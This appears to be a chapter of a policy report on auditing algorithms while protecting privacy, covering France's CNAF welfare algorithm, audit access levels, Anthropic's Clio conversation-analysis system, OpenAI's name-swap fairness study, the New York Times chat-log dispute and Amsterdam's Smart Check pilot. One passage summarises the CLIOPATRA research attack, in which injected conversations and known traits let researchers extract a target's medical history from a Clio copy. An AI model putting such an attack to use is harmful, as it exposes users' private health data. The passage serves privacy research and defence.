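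On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of its current algorithm. Its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), describes this algorithm as more transparent. But the coalition is challenging the previous version, which CNAF used until that month. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it had requested that version's code on 28 January and had not received an answer. CNAF had always refused to disclose the code in use, so the 2023 audit must have relied on an even older version.

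The latest code does little for people who want to contest an earlier decision, because they need the version that produced it.

### Is it enough to query the model?

Zaccour and colleagues draw on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can do more when they have more access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, while white-box access adds all of them and lets the auditor retrain the model. Casper and colleagues also include "outside-the-box" access, which lets the auditor see documents about how the developers built and tested the system.

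An auditor with black-box access to the bank's model could invent two applicants who differ only in income and compare their scores. With dozens of inputs, though, no one can try every combination. The auditor could easily miss a rule that lowers the score only for people who have changed jobs twice and live in the south of the city. Someone who can read the model might find that rule, and a document from the developers might explain why they added it.

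The argument is convincing when the aim is to find out why a model behaves as it does. For measuring a group disparity, however, records of real decisions matter more than the model's inner workings. The Dutch investigators measured large gaps without examining the algorithm. The French auditors read the formula but could not say how many people it affected. White-box access would also not show whether the bank's loan officers overrule the model more often in favour of group A.

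Casper and colleagues also argue that fuller access is feasible and makes the audited organisation more credible. This gives organisations some reason to cooperate, though mainly those that expect a good result.

### Ways to get the data

| Route | What the auditor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Counts for each group | The auditor must trust them and cannot look for causes |
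| Remote or on-site analysis | Results from complete records that stay with the organisation | The organisation has to cooperate, or a law has to make it |
| Trusted third party | Totals that combine the organisation's decisions with someone else's data on ethnicity | Someone has to hold those data |
| Freedom of information | Documents, and sometimes code, from public bodies | Slow, and the code may be out of date |
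| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Internal data from very large online platforms and search engines | Does not cover banks or welfare agencies |
| A regulator's powers | Potentially everything it needs | Regulators often lack the staff and expertise |

Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish noisy totals by default and let auditors investigate further through remote analysis or controlled access to real, complete records. This seems sensible because most people whose data are in the system would be exposed only through the published totals, which are nearly harmless. An auditor who finds no gap in the totals may not need to see anyone's record.

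Remote analysis already works in at least some cases. In an audit of recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, outside auditors sent queries and received totals protected by differential privacy. Unlike readers of a published table, they could ask follow-up questions. However, both companies had agreed to take part.

Veale and Binns proposed trusted third parties in 2017 to reduce discrimination without making each company collect sensitive data. In the Dutch student grant audit, the national statistics office was the third party. Using a third party also keeps people's ethnicity from those who decide on their applications, so a loan officer could not misuse it.

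Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest right to data. It requires very large platforms to give data access to vetted researchers, including some from civil society organisations. According to Zaccour and colleagues, these data can include training data, performance figures and source code, and a company cannot refuse access purely for commercial reasons. Platforms should pseudonymise or anonymise personal data unless that would make the research impossible. The simulations suggest that this exception will matter, because a file without key inputs can be useless for an audit even if it looks complete.

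Zaccour and colleagues see the Act as a possible model for other sectors. Outside the large platforms, access still depends mostly on the organisation's goodwill. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. The British government dropped a biased visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it. Data protection authorities may have the legal power to demand records in such cases, but they usually choose other kinds of investigation.

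### Does Article 4a shut out external auditors?

Article 4a applies only to special category data, so it does not stop an outside auditor from comparing men and women, but it may be a serious obstacle to comparing ethnic groups. Under the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must ensure that the data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this forbids an auditor even from looking at the records on the bank's own laptop, as the Dutch investigators did at the tax authority.

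But the ban can hardly cover everyone outside the bank. Many companies store their data with a hosting firm, and on the strictest reading none of them could test for bias. Article 4a also lets "authorised persons" see the data if they have a duty of confidentiality, and does not require them to be employees. Under the GDPR, a processor is not a third party. A bank could therefore argue that an audit firm working under its instructions is not an "other party" either, although the AI Act does not define the term.

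That argument helps the least independent auditors most. The bank chooses the firm, pays it and tells it what to do with the data. A journalist or university researcher who decides what to test is a separate controller, and much more clearly an "other party". Regulators are in a better position because they can process the data under their own legal powers instead of relying on the bank's permission.

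Independent auditors can still ask for totals, as long as these are anonymous. They could also write the test themselves, have the bank's staff run it on the real records, and receive only the noisy results. The simulations suggest that this would be accurate enough to tell whether a gap exists. Auditors would have to trust the bank to use the right records, so a regulator should be able to compare a random sample of them with the original applications. The regulator could leave ethnicity out of that check if it only needs to confirm the decisions, but someone with the legal right to see the group labels would have to check those.

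## How can a chatbot's maker study its performance without reading private conversations?

A bank can judge its loan model from a table of decisions and repayments, but a chatbot's maker has no such table. People use the same assistant to fix code, interpret a blood test and write to a landlord, and the best evidence of whether it helped them is in their conversations.

Those conversations also contain details about people who never used the chatbot. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of Lakisha, who uses a chatbot to help write a reference letter for Emily. Emily is as much a data subject as Lakisha, but she has not accepted the terms of service, cannot delete the chat and may not know it exists. If a user asks how to support a brother with depression, the chat may contain special category data about the brother.

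Some companies now have AI models read the conversations instead of their staff. This means fewer people see private details, but the results are harder to check.

### How Clio turns conversations into topics

The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
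2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the answers that are close together.
3. The software discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
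6. A model sorts the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.

If a user asks how to tell the owner of a village bakery about a cancer diagnosis, the first step might reduce the request to "get advice on discussing an illness at work". An analyst would see only the size and description of a group of such requests. Anthropic's broad definition of private information covers anything that could identify a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people.

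The method costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. When Anthropic applied it to a million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of the total.

### How accurate and how private are the results?

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did almost equally well in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues partly blame the test data, because Claude wrote those conversations evasively.

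Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, so Anthropic staff also had to read 200 real ones to test the system, even though it was meant to spare people from reading them. Safety software had flagged half of these conversations. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some topics and tended to keep the most harmful.

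In a privacy test, a model scored 5,000 conversations at different stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% in the summaries produced by the first step, and to zero in the final descriptions. At 1.5%, a run on a million conversations would produce about 15,000 summaries with private details, although these stay in a secure environment that few employees can enter.

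The scoring model scored 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. However, the researchers had made the private examples by inserting fictional details into harmless descriptions, so the model might do worse on leaks unlike the ones they invented.

None of this is a mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues consider difficult to give for free text. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system that gives one. A model extracts keywords from the conversations, and the software then groups them and releases keyword counts with differential privacy. The guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions. But analysts lose detail, because the noise that protects individuals also hides rare topics.

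### An audit and an attack

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, and it remains in use. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that in about 0.01% of US conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for.

Anthropic has also let outsiders choose the questions. According to Anthropic (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in over half of theirs, people gave Claude tasks with serious consequences. The researchers received only counts and descriptions, and were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's staff checked the descriptions first and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations.

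Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports on a privacy audit of these results. Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify someone, and they failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking a copy of Clio on their own computers. They mixed artificial medical conversations with real public ones and played an attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. They extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they thought they had succeeded. The model that checks for private details missed major leaks. The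 attack worked on a smaller share of conversations in large datasets, such as one with 100,000 conversations.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. It announces the period a study covers only afterwards, it picks conversations at random, and people review the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers know a study's design in advance, so they or their acquaintances could plan an attack. The Imperial audit can't settle this disagreement because the auditors worked only with finished results.

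If Anthropic samples one conversation in 100 for a study, there is a 99% chance that it leaves out the conversation the attacker wants, and the attacker cannot improve those odds by adding more conversations. But this protection comes from Claude's popularity, and it would be weaker at a small company or in a study that included every conversation on a narrow subject.

### What the summaries miss

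Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it misses a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one such investigation, Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts that produced text for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

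The summaries also can't show what happened after a conversation ended. An analyst may learn that many people asked about blood tests, but not whether Claude interpreted the results correctly or whether anyone delayed seeing a doctor because of its answer.

A badly worded question can produce a false result. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude would find one in every conversation, and might report that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even when there was none. Its instructions also slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour, so the results may exaggerate misuse. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

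Mistakes like this are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people used the chatbots there more casually, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. The Stanford finding therefore depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks have serious consequences.

An independent auditor could repeat the staff's test by reading 200 random conversations and their summaries at Anthropic's offices. If 96% of the summaries were accurate, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The auditor would see the private details in those 200 conversations, but that seems reasonable in order to check conclusions about 250,000.

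### The same request under a different name

A list of topics doesn't show whether a chatbot treats its users equally. Eloundou and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer real requests with different names attached. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for instance because its memory feature had stored it. The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from paying users, used software to remove personal details, and generated new answers as if the user were called, say, Melissa or Anthony. They chose names that Americans associate with a gender and, in most cases, with one of four racial groups.

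The researchers avoided the main obstacle to fairness testing by assigning the names themselves, so they did not need to know or guess any real user's gender or race. The method is like sending a bank two invented applications that differ in only one respect.

Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers, which also reduced the need for staff to read the chats. The researchers showed it two answers without the names and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Earlier, when they had revealed who got which answer, the model had labeled nearly every difference harmful.

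Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some pairs look like stereotypes by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

$$H = \Pr(\text{stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{reverse stereotype}).$$

A user who asks for ideas for an "ECE" project could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT assumes education for 60% of women and 40% of men, a random pair of one woman and one man matches the stereotype (education for her, engineering for him) 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and reverses it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, for a net rate of 20%. If it assumed education half the time for everyone, both figures would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

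On random requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% and the others stayed below 1%. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of the answers. They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias as after it.

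These rates are low, but 0.1% of a billion requests is still a million. OpenAI added internal tests based on the study to track and reduce the problem.

The rates for race were mostly lower than for gender, but they are less certain because GPT-4o agreed less with human raters. The correlation between its ratings and theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. Eloundou and colleagues say that models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better, which is true overall, but Meta's largest Llama model reached 0.69 for Hispanic names. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that Hispanic users get equal treatment.

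The method also misses any unfairness that depends on something other than the name. The paper cites research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English. Swapping names can't reveal this gap, because the rest of the request stays the same, and the study covered only English. To find it, OpenAI would have to know more about its real users.

The study also does not test fairness to people like Emily. If ChatGPT wrote weaker reference letters for women than for men no matter who asked, swapping Lakisha's name would not reveal it.

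Because the requests are private, outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. But OpenAI published the instructions that give ChatGPT a user's name, so other researchers can run the same test on their own requests.

### Twenty million conversations in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT reproduces the newspaper's articles, and the evidence is in users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and wanted OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The Decoder (2025) reports that the newspaper sought 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million.

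OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million logs. It argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search for the relevant ones itself. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. In December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that, in her view, OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when identifying details were removed and a court order protected the data.

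In its appeal to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the law professor Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the privacy objection and the proposed search. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI says it has complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant conversations.

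Both sides had a point. If OpenAI was right that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant, only about 2,000 were relevant. A random sample of one million would have contained about 100 of those, enough to estimate to within about 20% how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. But the publishers also wanted examples involving particular articles, which a smaller sample could easily miss. And they had good reason not to rely on a search by the company they were suing, just as an auditor shouldn't let a bank choose which loan records to send.

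Removing names protects people less in a conversation than in a table of data. A colleague may still recognise someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a family quarrel. The people whom users wrote about had even less protection, since they could hardly object to the disclosure of chats they did not know about.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records of ChatGPT's output, from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and concealing its ability to search them, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*,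 adds allegations that OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations to measure possible infringement, and that it blacked out so much of the 20 million sample as to make it unusable.

The main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, was still before the court in November 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without a trial.

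Whatever the outcome, the dispute shows that a company's promise about its own staff doesn't bind a court. A system like Clio keeps analysts away from conversations, but the conversations still exist, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them. If the allegation about the 78 million is true, data that OpenAI collected to study its own product also became subject to such demands. By its account, Anthropic also agreed to produce five million conversations in another case.

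### What users are told

Anthropic says on its Clio help page that the system gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses any specific person's behaviour. This fairly describes the research use, but not safety investigations, which can identify an account and lead to an employee reading its conversations. In a separate notice, Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

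Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about privacy because outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. The court has not established that this happened. Even so, a user who reads that a company protects privacy could reasonably assume that strangers do not read the chats, so companies should say plainly when people read them and who those people work for.

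A clearer notice would not help Emily, because it would go to Lakisha. Deleting conversations sooner would protect both of them from courts and thieves, but it would also leave outside auditors with fewer conversations to check a company's summaries against.

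## How should the three claims be weighed when they cannot all be met?

In 2023 Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a computer model meant to find errors in welfare applications without treating any group unfairly. The city chose a model that people could read, tested it for bias, consulted representatives of the people it would assess and let journalists examine it. It abandoned the model before the end of the year. Few public bodies have revealed so much about a failure, so Smart Check is a good test of the rules that regulators and researchers propose for settling conflicts between the three claims.

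### What Smart Check did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

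The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution to the score for each input (and sometimes for pairs of inputs) and adds them up. Staff can therefore see how much the number of addresses raised someone's score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

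The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, which did not resemble the applications it would later assess. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The labels were also partly a matter of opinion, so if investigators had judged some group too harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

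### Four ways to compare two groups

Smart Check did not use nationality or sex, but the city needed both to test it. Nationality is legally easier to use than ethnicity, but it misses immigrants' children who have only a Dutch passport. The city also needed to know which flags were wrong, so it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine those the model flagged. The results had no consequences for the applicants, although officials went through their files again.

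Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch nationals worse by the second measure and everyone else worse by the others. The city chose the third measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations.

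That choice is defensible, but it does not treat innocent people equally. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others warranted investigation. If the city had lowered the share of other nationals who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of those who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not.

In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

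To correct the model, the developers gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose the training data contains 100 non-Western nationals, of whom 60 warranted investigation, and 100 Western nationals, of whom 40 did. Among the non-Western nationals, the two outcomes count equally if each of the 60 gets a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 gets 1.25. Among the Western nationals, they count equally if each of the 40 who warranted investigation gets 1.25 and each of the other 60 gets 0.83. The model is then less likely to treat a trait as a warning sign merely because it is common among non-Western nationals. The developers need to know everyone's nationality to calculate these weights, even though the finished model never uses it.

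After this correction, wrong flags were almost equally common among Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the journalists found that the gap between full-time parents and other people had widened, which the city had missed because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

### The objections and the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved of the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council persuaded them to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 it called on the city to abandon the experiment.

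The city went ahead, and in 2023 Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Some of this would have been easy to fix. The model was trained on files in which half the people warranted investigation, so it overestimated how common problems were, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The change in direction is harder to explain, and may partly be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men. Even if the model had no real tendency to treat the sexes differently, a gap at least that large would appear in about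 one pilot in nine.

It is also unclear whether the pilot allowed a fair comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody could tell whether caseworkers would have treated these applicants more fairly.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year, but he admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard for him to defend an algorithm with so much bias. Caseworkers kept screening applications, although the city's own test had found them biased too. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised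 report on their bias.

Each decision along the way favoured someone's interests:

| Decision | Who gained | Who gave something up |
|---|---|---|
| Use a readable model | Staff, who could see what raised a score | Nobody obvious |
| Link results to nationality and sex | Auditors, and groups whom the model treated badly | Applicants, whose data the city used for another purpose |
| Correct for nationality only | Non-Western nationals | Parents |
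| Keep individual records inside the city | Applicants, whose files stayed private | Journalists, who had to trust the city's totals |
| Run the pilot despite the objections | Officials, who wanted evidence from real cases | Applicants whom the model wrongly flagged |
| Stop the pilot | Future applicants whom the model would have wrongly flagged | Officials who believed they could improve it |

### Was the model necessary and proportionate?

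EU and UK data protection law requires organisations to ask this before they start any high-risk use of personal data. Under *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* (current version March 2023), guidance from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an organisation needs evidence of a problem and a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible solution. It must also show that it could not achieve its aim in a less intrusive way, and weigh its own interest against the risks to people. This guidance does not bind Amsterdam, but it is more detailed than most.

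The Participation Council considered Smart Check disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. That figure understates what the model might have found, since the model was meant to detect significant errors of any kind, not just fraud. The city predicted that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. But no formula determines how many needless home visits those benefits would justify, so reasonable people could accept every figure and still disagree about whether Smart Check was proportionate.

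The necessity test gives a clearer answer, at least in hindsight. A model is not necessary if it finds errors no better than caseworkers and sends more people to investigators. The city could not have known this in 2021, so it makes sense to repeat the test whenever new results arrive. The city could have learned more before any applicant faced consequences by extending the trial in which investigators only rechecked old files. Once it knew that its caseworkers were biased, it could also have tried retraining them, which requires no new model.

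### Does it help to write the trade-off down?

The ICO also wants organisations to document which interests conflict in each trade-off, which technical remedies they considered, why they rejected some of them, and how they ranked the remaining interests. Someone independent should approve the result, and the organisation should review it regularly. If it cannot find a balance that complies with the law, it should be ready to halt the system. The ICO's *Data protection by design*, part of its audit toolkit, adds that a sufficiently senior person should sign off the decision.

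Mathematics can inform such an assessment but not complete it. The ICO points out that differential privacy can measure how likely someone is to identify a person, but not how sensitive that identification would be.

Amsterdam did much of what the ICO recommends. It assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, recorded its choice of fairness measure and decided what the pilot had to achieve. This probably made it easier to stop the pilot, because officials could not claim success when the model failed on the measures they had chosen. But an assessment covers only the risks its writers think of. Nobody at the city had thought of parents, and a longer document by the same team might not have mentioned them either.

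The ICO's approach is also about to change. Binns and Gallo described these trade-offs for the ICO in 2019, when it was still working out how to audit AI. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 oblige it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). The ICO was still gathering evidence for the code in the autumn (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

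The ICO (2026) has consulted on new guidance about automated decisions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the rules are now more relaxed where an organisation uses no special category data for such decisions. The more relaxed rules would apply to the hypothetical bank's formula, even though the formula can still disadvantage an ethnic group.

### Different information for different people

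An organisation can avoid some conflicts by telling each audience only what it needs. The ICO suggests keeping two versions of an assessment, a technical one for specialists and a simpler one that explains how people's data affect their results. The simpler version is good practice but not legally required.

Amsterdam went further, giving journalists the code, several versions of the model and internal documents. The public got an entry in a national register of algorithms, which listed the sources and broad types of data, such as income and housing situation, but no individual applicant's details. This protected privacy well, and there was no sign that the journalists' greater access harmed anyone.

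However, people who see only the simple version cannot tell whether it is accurate. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The pilot contradicted the claim about accuracy and cast doubt on the one about equality. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still listed both as advantages, although it marked the tool as out of use. Someone with access to the technical results should therefore check the public version and correct it when the results change.

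This approach also cannot help when giving one person the information they need would harm another. An applicant who wants to check whether a caseworker treated a neighbour more leniently needs the neighbour's file, and a simpler summary from the city would not replace it.

### What say should the people affected have?

The IEAI (2025), a research institute for AI ethics in Munich, calls participation a fundamental right of citizens and has tried out a method for it in Amsterdam. Under the ICO's guidance, organisations must seek the views of the people whose data they will use, or of their representatives, unless there is a good reason not to, such as commercial confidentiality, security or disproportionate effort. A bank could therefore try to avoid asking anyone by claiming that its scoring method is confidential.

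The city removed inputs from Smart Check in response to the Participation Council's comments on the design, but the Council had no power to stop the project when it objected to it altogether. De Koning doubted that its members would ever have agreed, because they were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But their fear of a discriminatory system turned out to be reasonable. An organisation that consults people only about details should tell them so at the start.

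A veto would also be flawed, because fifteen people cannot speak for all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 recipients, some of whom might prefer a well-tested model to a biased caseworker. People who already receive benefits may have different interests from new applicants. The elected city council had a better claim to decide between residents, but officials told its members about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. It would have been better to ask for a public vote in 2021, with the Participation Council's objections attached.

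### Are the trade-offs real?

All these rules assume that the aims conflict. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) looked at five aims: fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness against manipulated inputs, and honesty about uncertainty. For every pair, he found research in which a method that served one aim harmed the other.

Some of these conflicts are easy to overlook. Suppose the bank's software returns "uncertain" when it cannot predict whether an applicant will repay. If the model is less accurate for group B, the software will return "uncertain" more often for that group, so loan officers will get less help with its applicants. Explanations can also be less faithful to the model for some groups than for others, or hide that the model relies on a protected attribute.

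Cresswell's best argument is his practical recommendation to rank the aims before development and test all of them after every change, since improving one can cause damage that nobody is looking for. This happened within fairness itself when Amsterdam's correction for nationality made matters worse for parents. But he deliberately searched only for harmful interactions, and finding one for each pair of aims does not show that it is large or unavoidable. For fairness and explainability, he also gives examples in only one direction, although he set out to cover both.

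Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Position*. They argue that developers often create needless conflicts by suppressing every statistical link with a sensitive attribute, when only some of those links are unfair. A causal model, they say, would let developers remove the unfair links and keep the rest.

The researchers tested this on invented data about hospital patients' risk of needing to return within 30 days. In their model, age affected the risk partly through laboratory results, which they considered a legitimate reason to treat patients differently, but age was also related to insurance type, which they considered an unfair reason. Adding noise to all the data reduced accuracy and still let an attacker infer people's insurance from other facts. Using the causal diagram to remove only the unsuitable inputs gave the best results on fairness, privacy and explainability.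 But a method with less causal knowledge did better at a hospital that had not supplied training data.

The result is encouraging but limited. Insurance type was both the unfair input and the private information that needed protection, so removing it helped with both problems. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a single example to illustrate their point, and that a wrong diagram can lead to the wrong corrections. Even a correct diagram does not determine what is fair. At Smart Check, having many addresses might be a sign of errors in an application, but also of insecure housing. Even if researchers measured both effects perfectly, the city would still have to decide whether to use the number of addresses against people.

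A more suspicious view is that privacy is often an excuse, and that organisations would find a way to allow scrutiny if they wanted to. The best evidence for this is Amsterdam. The GDPR barred the city from sharing records of how it had scored real applicants, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. So the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. In earlier investigations, public agencies had stonewalled the same journalists for months or even years.

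But Amsterdam was confident in its model when it agreed to cooperate, so its example shows that such an audit is possible but doesn't show that other organisations refuse in bad faith. The work took a lot of time, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Organisations can also withhold information without citing privacy. When Amnesty International asked NNIT, a supplier to Danish welfare authorities, about its contracts, the company cited confidentiality obligations, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

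An organisation that refuses to hand over individual records may well be protecting the people in them. One way to check its motives is to ask it to run a test itself and publish only totals for large groups. If it refuses that too, privacy is probably not the main reason.

### What better technique cannot settle

Asking who would still object if the technique worked perfectly helps separate technical problems from choices about whose interest should prevail. If Amsterdam could prove that it had run the journalists' tests correctly, the journalists would have little need to see anyone's file. If the bank explained a refusal with an invented borrower instead of a real one, the applicant could still learn what to change, and no earlier customer would lose any privacy. Better methods can remove most of the conflict in both cases.

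The choice between fairness measures is only partly technical. A perfect Smart Check would never wrongly flag anyone, so both groups would have equal results on three of the four measures, though the share of each group flagged could still differ. Greater accuracy therefore makes the choice less important, but every real model makes mistakes, and somebody has to decide who should bear them. No calculation can determine how many extra wrong flags among parents are acceptable in return for fewer among migrants.

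Other objections would apply even to a perfect model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, questioned whether it should use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Such a tool might need much of the same personal data, but the people who gave up some privacy would be the ones who could benefit.

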